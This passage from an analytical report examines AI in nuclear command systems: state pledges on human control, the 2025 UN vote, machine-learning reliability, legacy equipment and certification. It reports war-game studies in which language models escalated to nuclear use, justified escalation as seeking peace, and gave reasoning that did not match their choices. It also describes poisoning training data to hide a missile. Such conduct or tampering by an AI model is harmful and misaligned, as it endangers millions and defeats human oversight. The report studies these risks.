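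The 2022 sentence makes no exception for later strikes. It applies "in all cases", and to ending nuclear use as well as beginning it. The moral reason for human control also covers later strikes, since the tenth may kill as many people as the first. McGuire's distinction is strategic and concerns a threshold. It also shows that officials can sincerely support human control and still disagree about when it stops.

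### The United Nations vote

The UN General Assembly first addressed the subject on 1 December 2025. Mexico led the effort, according to OKDIARIO's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026). In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. They urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use, and invited them to explain voluntarily how they carry out those policies.

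Read literally, the resolution's demand covers more than any national pledge. It applies to whole systems, so it would include software that schedules repairs to a communications link as well as software that reports an attack. But it may require less human involvement at each point. "Control and oversight" could mean that an official reviews the software once a year, whereas a human in the loop has to approve the action itself. The resolution is not legally binding.

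The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained. Every nuclear-armed state therefore declined to support a demand for human control, including the four that had already promised some form of it.

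Mennesson and Harjani, of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describe the reasons that several governments gave in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026):

- Russia thought it premature to discuss the issue in the General Assembly before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves.
- France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text ignored the potential benefits of AI for NC3. China's reasoning was similar.
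- Pakistan argued that the text left out risks beyond NC3, and that it overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run these systems and what they disclose about them.

None of these is an objection to human control, but Mennesson and Harjani paraphrase the explanations and give none for Israel or North Korea.

Another vote on the same day helps to show whether states objected to human control or to outside rules. The Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Britain and France, which had opposed the nuclear text, neither opposed this one nor abstained, so they evidently objected to a resolution about nuclear systems and not to UN discussion of military AI as such. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against both. Klare reports that the American delegation saw the general resolution as a step towards "a global governance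 regime" with central control over the technology. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, so its position on outside rules had hardened.

The vote looks like a refusal by Britain and France, and probably by the United States, to let other states set rules for all of NC3. China's abstention a year after the Biden–Xi statement fits this reading, as does India's willingness to endorse human decision-making in 2026 after abstaining in 2025. Russia's stated reason concerned where the discussion should take place. It had made no comparable pledge, so its vote is weak evidence of what it would accept. The votes of Israel and North Korea are even weaker evidence, because neither state gave any reported reasons.

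In the preamble, the Assembly acknowledged that AI might help to verify disarmament but did not mention any benefits for running nuclear forces. In their objection, Britain, France and the United States asked for those benefits to be recognised. They would have had little reason to do so if their restraint came from a belief that AI had no place outside logistics.

### The search for a firmer commitment in 2026

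The Assembly had put the subject on the agenda for its next session, and the disarmament committee discussed it in October 2026, when India made its statement. No successor to resolution 80/23 had drawn press attention by early December, although one may have passed with little coverage. Wider diplomacy was going poorly. *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes that a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended in May without consensus.

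At a December meeting, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, none of which has a nuclear command system, called for human control over nuclear arms and warned about AI in command and early warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

The United States and China have talked more about AI since 2024, but they have not publicly gone beyond that year's statement on human control over nuclear use. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The two leaders met again in September, and their governments described the result differently, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*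 (2026). China's account included the general principle that "AI must be kept under human control", while the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) and a channel for reporting incidents.

The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could matter for nuclear safety even though it does not address who may order a launch. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that news of an AI incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Prompt notice might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

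Trump and Xi came closest to a new pledge in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That would surely cover a nuclear strike. But an officer who starts a program and watches it choose is also "involved", whereas the 2024 sentence puts the decision itself under human control.

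The evidence for the understanding is also thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

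Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen for a three-way declaration. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists the other subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts, but not AI. A declaration by the three largest nuclear powers would have been an obvious place to bring Russia into the pledge on human control. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

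### How firm the promises are

The written commitments have not grown stronger since 2024. The Trump administration published no Nuclear Posture Review in 2025, so the US promise of 2022 still rested on a document from the previous administration. China's white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, returned to broader wording on human control of AI, which does not specify what a human must control or when. Neither amounts to a withdrawal, but other countries have less to hold leaders to when those leaders stop repeating a commitment.

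It would also be hard to check whether states were following a rule that only humans may decide on nuclear use. Cold War arms treaties limited missiles and launchers, which satellites could photograph. Inspectors can't count software in the same way. Two command centres could look identical even if an officer in one approves every warning before it goes to the leader, and the program in the other sends warnings before the officer sees them. An inspector who read the code would learn how to attack the system, so any military would have good reason to refuse. Even a state that agreed to an inspection could install different software the next day.

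Some experts have proposed more modest steps. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit red lines against AI that decides on nuclear use or attacks nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that neither government has officially endorsed the proposals. A shared definition would let both sides recognise a breach if evidence of one came out, though it would not let either see the other's software.

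Even without inspections, leaders will probably keep the promise that only humans may decide on nuclear use for now, because letting a machine decide would mean giving up their greatest power. Autocrats have at least as much reason as elected leaders to hold on to that power. A leader who expected to die in a first strike might choose differently, which is how dead-hand systems come about.

The promise about "informing" decisions faces more pressure. Vaddi thinks AI might detect an attack sooner, combine intelligence faster and recommend which targets to strike or leave out. A commander could adopt all of these tools and still truthfully say that a human decides. If governments hold back from them, they must have some other reason, such as doubt that the software would work.

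## The view that AI is not reliable enough

Doubts about whether AI works well enough for nuclear command predate the official pledges. In 2019 Jack Shanahan, then a serving general, ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office responsible for spreading AI through the American armed forces. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) reports that he told an audience at Georgetown University that no one in the Defense Department supported AI more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command and control was "one area where I pause".

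### Starting where mistakes are cheap

Shanahan explained his reasoning at the US Naval Academy while he held that job. Conservative Daily News' *DOD Focuses Early AI Use on 'Low Consequence' Applications*, a reprint of a Defense Department article, quotes him: "We start with low-consequence use cases for a reason." The department was then applying AI to humanitarian assistance and predictive maintenance, narrow uses that made it easier to judge whether the software had worked. Shanahan did not think AI was ready for nuclear command or missile defence, where a failure would do far more harm.

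Shanahan said that all the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, were asking for AI for decision support, such as writing an operational plan in two weeks instead of two years. He agreed that the reward would be great if the software got the plan right, but said nobody had proved that the reward justified the risk. This is unusually direct evidence that doubts about reliability shaped what the Pentagon tried first, because it comes from the official in charge, who was turning down a popular request.

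Groll (2019), in *The Pentagon's AI Chief Prepares for Battle*, reports that Shanahan's "lower consequence missions" included speeding up requests for artillery fire. A wrong coordinate in such a request could kill the soldiers who asked for help. The rule ranked uses by how much harm a mistake could do, so these missions were "lower consequence" only relative to uses such as nuclear command, which ranked highest.

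Shanahan was also talking about AI as it stood in 2019. Better software could in principle meet his objection, unlike the moral objection. How hard that would be depends on why machine learning fails and how anyone could show that the failures had been fixed.

### Faults that come with learning from data

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), the Stanford cyber-policy scholar Herbert Lin describes machine learning as fundamentally statistical, and most of its faults follow from that. Today's language models use deep learning, a many-layered kind of machine learning. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), Saltini considers deep learning unfit for high-stakes uses such as nuclear decisions because it is unreliable, opaque, easy to attack and hard to align with human values.

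No nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so engineers would have to use missile tests, space launches and simulated attacks to train a program to recognise one. The simulations are based on what their designers expect an enemy to do, so the program may be good at recognising only the attacks they expected.

A program can also learn the wrong thing from good data. For example, engineers might train a detector on satellite images of 500 missile tests and thousands of harmless heat sources, such as forest fires and gas flares. If nearly all the tests took place at a few ranges in clear weather, the detector may score well by recognizing the terrain around those ranges, which in its data goes with launches. It would do just as well on images the engineers had held back to check it, since those show the same ranges. It may then miss a missile launched from a forest road under cloud. Lin's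 reminder that correlation is not causation applies here. Engineers can collect more varied images, but that protects only against the shortcuts they have thought of.

A program that has learned the right pattern can still misclassify unfamiliar inputs. A standard classifier has to put everything it receives into one of its categories, so it assigns a new type of missile, or distorted readings from an ageing sensor, to whichever category fits best. Engineers can add a check that flags inputs far from the training data. This helps, but they have to tune the check on examples too, and it can miss an unfamiliar input that looks ordinary. Rule-based software also handles unexpected situations badly, as Saltini acknowledges, but an engineer can read its rules and list at least some of the situations they don't cover.

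Programs of this kind usually attach a score to each answer. A score of 0.99 means a 99 per cent chance of being right only if about 99 in 100 of the answers with that score turn out to be right. Engineers can check this on the data they have, but on inputs unlike those data the score may stay high while the answers get worse. A commander would then see a warning with a high score that no longer reflected its chance of being right.

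Language models have a similar fault, called hallucination. They produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a false sentence can be as likely a continuation as a true one. If an officer asks for a summary of 40 intelligence reports on a naval base, the model might include a submarine's departure that appears in none of them, in the same tone as the accurate parts. Checking the summary against the reports could reveal the error, but it might take an afternoon. Saltini notes that image-recognition programs also detect objects that are not there, which could lead a warning system to report a missile that does not exist. She sees a use for hallucination in training and war games, where an unrealistic scenario might prepare staff for surprises.

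Opacity makes all these faults harder to repair. In a rule-based program, an engineer can correct the rule behind a false alarm and work out which other inputs the change affects. A large learned program stores what it has learned in billions or even trillions of numbers, and nobody can identify the ones that caused the mistake. Engineers can add the failed case to the training data and retrain the program. This may remove the false alarm, but it also changes numbers that govern other cases, so the old test results become weak evidence of how the program will behave. Saltini writes that techniques exist for making such programs easier to follow, but that they currently reduce the performance of the largest models somewhat.

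One fair objection is that people are opaque too. An experienced radar operator may be unable to say exactly how she tells a flock of birds from an aircraft. Lin thinks a statistical explanation is enough for many purposes. A mechanic who knows that a certain vibration precedes pump failure can open the pump and check it without knowing why. The lack of a causal explanation matters more when nobody can check the answer before acting on it.

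Finally, data can be wrong, either by accident or because somebody has tampered with them. Lin gives the example of the false alarm of November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a working American warning computer. He argues that an AI program that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real. A realistic training tape contains just what the sensors would report in a real attack, so someone had to look outside the data to discover the error. A more accurate program would not have helped, and might have matched the tape to an attack with even greater confidence.

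Tampering can happen before or after training. An intruder could relabel 200 training images of a particular missile as gas flares, and the program would learn to ignore that missile but still pass every test that did not include it. After training, an enemy could change what the program's sensors receive, using decoys or alterations to an object's appearance too small for a person to notice. Saltini considers present defences against such attacks inadequate. Past error rates are also a poor guide to how the program would perform under attack, because they were measured on inputs that nobody had chosen to defeat it.

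### Rare attacks and false alarms

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a program with very few of these faults could raise more false alarms than real ones. In an illustrative case that favors the software, a warning system assesses 1,000 events a year, such as space launches, fires and sensor glitches. It catches every real attack and raises one false alarm for every 100,000 events, or one a century. The chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000.

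Over 1,000 years, such a system would produce about ten false alarms and one true alarm. Any given alarm would therefore have a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9 per cent, of being true. In general, if *a* is the expected number of real attacks a year and *f* is the expected number of false alarms a year, the share of alarms that are true is *a* / (*a* + *f*). Here that is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01).

| False alarm rate | Average wait for a false alarm | Share of alarms that are true |
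|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 events | 100 years | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million events | 1,000 years | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million events | 100,000 years | 99% |

An alarm that is probably false can still be valuable. Here it raises the chance that a given event is an attack from one in a million to one in 11, which is ample reason to wake senior officers and check other sources but far too weak to justify launching missiles.

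The result also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, which no sensor can measure. If a severe crisis raised the yearly chance to 1 in 10, an alarm from the same system would be true about 91 per cent of the time. Somebody has to judge how severe the crisis is, which means judging what the other side's leaders intend. Lin lists intent among the subjective assessments for which AI is least suited, because they have no clear correct answer to train or test against. A crisis might also produce more false alarms, since both sides would be moving forces and flying aircraft in unusual ways.

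Adding a second sensor greatly reduces false alarms if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two systems that each make a false alarm once in 100,000 events would both make one on the same event only once in 10 billion. But if one in ten of the first system's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, the pair gives a joint false alarm once in a million events, and an alarm from both is only 50 per cent likely to be true. This is a reason to be wary of a single program that merges infrared and radar data, and of separate programs trained on the same simulated attacks, because a fault in the shared program or training data could trigger both alarms at once.

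### How much testing it would take

A buyer has no reason to believe a claimed rate of one false alarm per 100,000 events until somebody has demonstrated it. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no worse, testers need about 300,000 independent trials without a false alarm. A system with exactly the claimed rate would get through *n* trials without one with probability (1 − 0.00001)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent at about 300,000 trials. If one false alarm occurs, testers need about 474,000 trials in total.

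At 1,000 real events a year, 300,000 trials would take 300 years. Demonstrating the best failure rate in the table, one in 100 million, would require about 300 million trials without a failure.

Computers can run 300,000 simulated events in far less time, but the trials have to be independent and resemble what the sensors will really detect. If engineers generate them by varying the weather and the angle in 50 basic scenarios, they learn a great deal about those scenarios, but the test omits any situation that nobody thought to simulate. The 1979 training tape is an example, because engineers simulating sensor data have no reason to include a case where training data enters the system by mistake.

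Testing for missed attacks raises a different problem, because the attacks would have to be simulated. To show with the same confidence that a system catches at least 99 in every 100 attacks, testers would need it to detect 299 simulated attacks in a row.

Since no one can demonstrate such low error rates directly, a sensible buyer looks for uses in which something else limits the damage. Lin proposes six conditions that make a use of AI in nuclear forces less risky. Three of them match what participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop looked for: low stakes, time for people to review the output, and a clear right answer to compare it with. The other three are new:

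- Companies are already building something similar, so the military can learn from their experience.
- The rest of the system still works if people switch the AI off.
- Some independent safeguard can prevent the worst result if the AI fails.

Predictive maintenance can meet all six conditions. Lin contrasts choosing targets in advance, when planners can examine each recommendation, with choosing them during a battle, when they can't. He does not think anyone can put the conditions on a single scale, but suggests that a use of AI makes more sense the more of them it meets.

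One weakness of counting conditions is that it gives all six equal weight. A warning program might meet three of them because it resembles a commercial product, is easy to switch off and has an independent radar as backup, yet still fail on the size of the consequences and the time for review. Those two surely deserve more weight than resemblance to a commercial product, and Lin's examples suggest that he would agree.

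### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Most experiments on AI and nuclear decisions test language models, because researchers can describe a crisis to them in words. A 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which had language models act for invented nations in a war game, started much of this work. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models in that study escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases a game ended with nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. As an example of what she means by misalignment, Saltini cites a simulation with five models in which one justified moving towards nuclear war by saying that it just wanted peace in the world.

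Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared the choices of language models and human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts', and shifted when the researchers changed details of the scenario.

These early studies are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the models several times. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which are more recent. Each model played the leader of one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

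On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match that intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them as descriptions without numbers. Both sides moved at the same time. A nuclear action carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that escalated it by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

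At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once; in the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly.

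The most useful result on reliability is that GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in only 17 per cent of games without a deadline, and lost all four of those it played against the other models. In games with a deadline it crossed that threshold every time and won six out of eight. A tester who had run only the first kind of game would have judged the model to be restrained. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Whichever explains the change, a single set of tests is a poor guide to how a model will behave in other conditions.

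The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide to their choices either, so an officer who read only the explanation would not always have predicted the recommendation. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately but still chose restraint. Its actions matched its reasoning much more closely under deadlines.

Payne's game has serious limits as evidence about nuclear war. The models played it 21 times, too few for firm statistics. No people played it, so the comparison with human restraint relies on the historical record, in which leaders faced real deaths. The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, and civilian deaths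 did not count against their scores. A model that kept escalating may therefore have been playing the game well.

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI tested models with single questions instead of a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Military officers reviewed a subset and judged all of it valid. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country was making the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers.

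In an escalation scenario, models had to recommend no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did so most often, in 23 per cent. Nearly all of the models' nuclear choices were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear force most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also chose no escalation more often than any other model. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might be a reasonable reading of North Korea's position or a stereotype from the training data, and the researchers say they cannot tell from their design whether such differences are appropriate.

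The models were often inconsistent. When a model received the same escalation prompt five times, with only the order of the options changed, all five answers agreed on just 43 per cent of prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. The researchers used a setting that makes answers partly random, so an operator could make the models more consistent by changing it. The order of the options would still matter, and consistent answers can still be wrong. At the researchers' setting, someone who relied on a single answer would often have received a different recommendation by asking again.

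A model's recommendations can also change with details that should be irrelevant, such as the language it reasons in. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether associations in the training data of a particular language can make a model more restrained. Jensen and colleagues report its finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, even though the missiles in the scenario are the same.

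### What a game can show about nuclear command

These experiments refute the idea that language models can be trusted to fall back on caution, since Payne's games include many cases where they did not. The experiments also show that a model's advice can depend on a deadline, the name of a country or the language of the question, which matters to anyone considering such a model for a planning staff. Having the models choose from a menu is somewhat realistic, because military planners prepare several courses of action for a leader to compare, as Jensen and colleagues point out.

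In Payne's study, 95 per cent of games went nuclear, but that figure does not measure how often a model would give bad advice in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues did not specify right answers, so their figures are not error rates. In both studies the model chose what a state should do, whereas officials who want AI in nuclear command mostly talk about using it to sort sensor data and summarise reports. The results are even less relevant to other kinds of machine learning, such as a radar classifier, which does not process language and so makes no judgements about escalation.

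The menus also leave out an important kind of failure, which is acting outside instructions. A model that can only pick from a list has no chance to search a database it has no permission to use or send a message that nobody asked for. A military that gave a model access to its networks would need to know how reliably the model kept within its authorised limits, and a test of its choices about escalation could not show that.

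### Better models and the faults that would remain

People who want more AI in nuclear command have two good replies. One is that models improve quickly, so any list of their mistakes soon goes out of date. Saltini concedes that engineers may well solve some current limitations, though she expects new risks that nobody can yet predict. Hallucination and inconsistent answers seem the faults most likely to become less common. Large models may also become less opaque if researchers find ways to interpret them without reducing their performance.

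The other reply is that old software and human operators also fail, so a new system should be compared with them rather than with perfection. If today's warning system gives a false alarm every 20 years and a new one would give one every 100, refusing the new one makes everybody less safe. The old system could not pass the 300,000-trial test either. If a rule-based system had classified 1,000 events a year for 40 years without a false alarm, that record would show only that its false alarms occur less than about once every 13 years.

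This reply is right about the standard, but the comparison still needs evidence. The obvious test is to run the new program alongside the old one, without letting it alert anybody, and compare their judgments. Ten years without a false alarm would cover 10,000 events and, by the same arithmetic, show that the new program raises false alarms less often than about once every three years. A buyer would have to wait years, or trust simulations, before replacing a system with a longer record. If a program follows written rules, engineers can also judge it by reading them.

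Rapid improvement makes reliability harder to establish. Each new version of a learned program is in effect a new program, so a clean record for last year's version is weak evidence that this year's is reliable. A military can build up a long record only by skipping improvements and running an old model.

A better model would still have no real nuclear attacks to learn from. A training tape could still feed it the same false data, and an enemy would adapt to it as to any other defence. It could cut false alarms, but attacks would remain so rare that proving the improvement might take longer than the system stays in service. It also could not look up what a foreign leader intends.

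Saltini proposed in 2023 that the five nuclear-armed states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to a moratorium on high-risk AI models in nuclear command. She means large deep-learning models that affect decisions, and would treat less risky software differently. In her 2025 brief, she sees the most benefit in narrow functions with built-in backup systems and human oversight. Some of the experts she consulted think deep learning could bring strategic benefits through faster analysis and better predictions, though they accept that the risks are substantial. The engineering case is a good reason for states to wait before using deep learning for warning or advice.

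## The view that old equipment and fixed procedures keep AI out

A military may also leave AI out of nuclear command because its equipment cannot support it. According to Cortino and Murphy, the United States last gave its NC3 a major upgrade in the 1980s and has otherwise added to it piece by piece. Much of it predates modern machine learning and is not connected to ordinary networks. If old equipment is what keeps AI out, the restraint is partly accidental and may fade as new hardware arrives.

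### What a learned model needs

Machine learning needs digital data, a computer powerful enough to run the model, a connection that supplies new readings, and a way to install updates. Old nuclear equipment makes all four hard to provide.

Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, that engineers built many NC3 components on analogue technology and are only now converting them to digital designs. An analogue sensor carries its signal as a varying voltage, so it leaves no file of past readings for a program to learn from unless somebody attaches a converter and a recorder. Digital records can also be hard to use, because separate services built separate systems. Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024) reports that General Cotton said STRATCOM had "a long way to go" in centralising its data,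 and that incompatible formats were slowing it down.

Old equipment is too limited for large AI models, but it can run small ones. One American nuclear message system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019, and each disk holds about a megabyte. An image-recognition program with 25 million learned numbers, at four bytes each, would fill 100 such disks, and a modest language model with 8 billion numbers, at two bytes each, would fill 16,000. But a simple learned formula that weights 40 sensor readings needs only about 40 numbers, and a computer from the 1970s could run it. Engineers can also train a model on a modern machine and install only the result on the old one.

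Connections are a harder problem. A program that watches for missiles needs a link to the sensors to receive readings as they arrive, and every new link could let an intruder in. A program that predicts pump failures could work from a file that a technician carries over once a week. That keeps the system off the network, although an infected file can still do harm. Updates have to come in by the same routes, and a nuclear system's owners have good reason to want few of them.

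Software that follows written rules can run on much less powerful hardware than machine learning needs, so the United States could automate part of its air defence in the 1950s. Old hardware can explain why a system lacks machine learning, but not why a state would avoid automation.

### The floppy disks

The most famous piece of old nuclear equipment is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), an American network that relays orders to missile, bomber and other units. The main official account of it is *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The system had 175 users, and nuclear commanders used it mainly to send and receive emergency action messages, the coded orders that tell crews what to do.

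SACCS ran on an IBM Series/1, a 1970s computer, and stored its data on 8-inch floppy disks. Programmers had written its software in assembly language, which typically works only on the make of computer it was written for, so the Air Force could not simply move the software to a newer machine. Some reports exaggerated the age of the disks. Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye* puts their service at more than 50 years. The system was that old, since it became fully operational in January 1968, but GAO describes the disks as a 1970s device.

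When asked in 2016 why the system was still in use, a Pentagon spokeswoman replied that "in short, it still works", according to the American public radio station WRVO (2016). That is a sensible reason to leave a nuclear message system alone, but it applies to other government computers too. The two oldest systems on GAO's list held tax records. Both were about 56 years old, slightly older than SACCS, and they too used assembly language. A payroll system for the Department of Veterans Affairs was as old as SACCS. Large organisations often keep old computers because replacing them is expensive and disruptive, so nuclear caution probably explains only part of the delay.

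In March 2016 the Defense Department planned to swap the floppy disks for secure digital cards by late fiscal year 2017, and to replace the whole system by fiscal year 2020 for $60 million. Both plans seem to have slipped. Insinna's *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* reports that the Air Force replaced the disks in June 2019 with what an officer called a "highly secure solid state digital storage solution". That October it was still looking for a replacement for SACCS, and its officers declined to discuss the search. According to PC Gamer's *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks*, the 1970s computer was likely to stay for a while.

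Lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Airforce Technology's *SACCS system* describes a contract worth only $6.1 million for ITT Exelis to put modern data storage into the SACCS network.

None of these accounts mentions AI, and a learned model would probably have added little. A relay has to deliver an order exactly as the sender wrote it, so there is nothing to predict or classify. The floppy disks are good evidence that nuclear equipment changes slowly, but they do little to show that old equipment kept out an AI system somebody wanted.

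### What isolation protects and what it costs

Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron maintained SACCS, argued that the system's age helped keep it secure. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," he told Insinna. An IP address is the number that identifies a machine on the internet or a similar network. A distant attacker has no ordinary way to reach a computer that lacks one.

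A disloyal technician or a supplier of spare parts could still tamper with the system, even though The Washington Times (2019) wrote that people considered it unhackable because it predated the internet. Hays thinks that old and analogue designs reduce exposure to some modern cyberattacks, but that the danger grows where engineers connect them to newer digital equipment. Such connections were already increasing, and Rossi acknowledged that the Air Force had recently changed SACCS to improve its speed or connectivity.

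The old network also has a good record. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), by Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, quotes General John Hyten, who told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months as head of STRATCOM. Hyten was still uneasy, because the equipment was 50 years old and he could not "effectively explain" why it worked so well. If the commander cannot explain a system, his engineers will find it hard to predict how a new component would affect it. This gives his successors a reason to change as little as possible, even though they also have reason to worry about faults that nobody understands.

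Keeping old equipment working takes scarce parts and unusual skills. GAO found that spare parts for SACCS were obsolete and hard to find. Technicians usually replace a failed circuit board in a modern computer, but Insinna describes SACCS repairers spending hours at a microscope to replace a copper wire on a single board. The Air Force hired civilians for this work, some with more than a decade of experience, because airmen would have needed years of training. The Air Force also depends on single suppliers for some repairs. Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin to Receive USAF Contract for ICBM Console Repair* reports a five-year contract, awarded without competition, to repair the consoles that crews use to launch Minuteman III missiles.

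SACCS was cheap to run by military standards, receiving $5.6 million in fiscal year 2016. The planned $60 million replacement would have cost almost 11 times that. The bigger risk is that a part will fail after the last person who can repair it has retired. The security argument for old equipment is persuasive only while a system stays isolated and repairable, and both conditions get harder to meet each year.

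### Certification

Even if the computer were replaced, new software would still need approval. Some NC3 systems go through nuclear certification, which Hays describes as a rigorous process to ensure that a system does exactly what it should, without adding any ambiguity, error or vulnerability to the chain of command, even in a crisis or under attack. Certified systems include the infrared satellites that watch for launches, the satellites that carry protected communications, and the nuclear explosion sensors carried mainly on GPS satellites. The detailed rules are classified, so outsiders cannot say what tests a learned model would face.

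To confirm that software does exactly what it should, testers need a complete statement of what it should do. For a message relay, the statement is short and requires every order to come out identical to the one that went in. For a program trained to recognise missile launches, engineers can state the aim, but they can define it only through examples of launches and non-launches. Testers can measure how often the program succeeds on such examples, but this does not show that it works exactly as intended.

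Retraining also complicates certification. Suppose the Space Force certifies a launch detector in 2028, and two years later an adversary deploys a missile with an unfamiliar exhaust. Engineers can leave the detector as it was certified, but it may then miss the new missile. Retraining it in effect creates a new program that must be certified. If approval takes as long as the adversary takes to change its missiles, the certified version will always be out of date.

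Certification need not exclude all machine learning, because engineers can freeze a model. It is a poor fit for models that are updated often, and it is hard to see how it could work at all for models that keep learning in service. Maintenance programs benefit greatly from frequent retraining, and engineers can retrain them every month if they run outside the certified equipment.

Certification may also be becoming a weaker check on warning data. The United States is moving from a few large satellites to networks of many smaller ones, some of them commercial. Hays warns that these networks may contribute to NC3 without being certified, and that the armed services are deploying them faster than anyone can decide how certification should apply. He asks how much weight officers should give such data compared with a report from a certified satellite. If an uncertified satellite used machine learning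 to sort its own images, AI could influence a warning even if no certified component used it.

### Crews and drills

People do much of the work between a launch order and a launch, and they follow a fixed script. A crew receives the message, decodes it, checks that it is valid and authentic, and goes through the steps that unlock the weapon. Two-person rules prevent anyone from completing the most dangerous steps alone. Each Minuteman III launch console has two operator stations.

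The two-person rule protects against a disloyal or confused officer because a colleague would have to go along with the officer's actions. A program could in principle do one operator's job, but an officer who managed to alter the program would then need no accomplice. A program that advised both officers would be a less drastic change, though it could mislead them both in the same way.

The military also tests crews much as it tests hardware. In 2020 STRATCOM issued an instruction on how the armed services should test nuclear weapon systems. The Nautilus Institute obtained a partly censored copy through a freedom of information request and published an analysis of it in March 2026. STRATCOM treats the reliability of "command and control procedures" as the probability that crews receive a valid order and perform every action needed to commit a weapon within the time limit. The time is measured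 from when the message goes out to when the weapon leaves. The services must report the results each year, along with any change in procedure and its effect on the mission.

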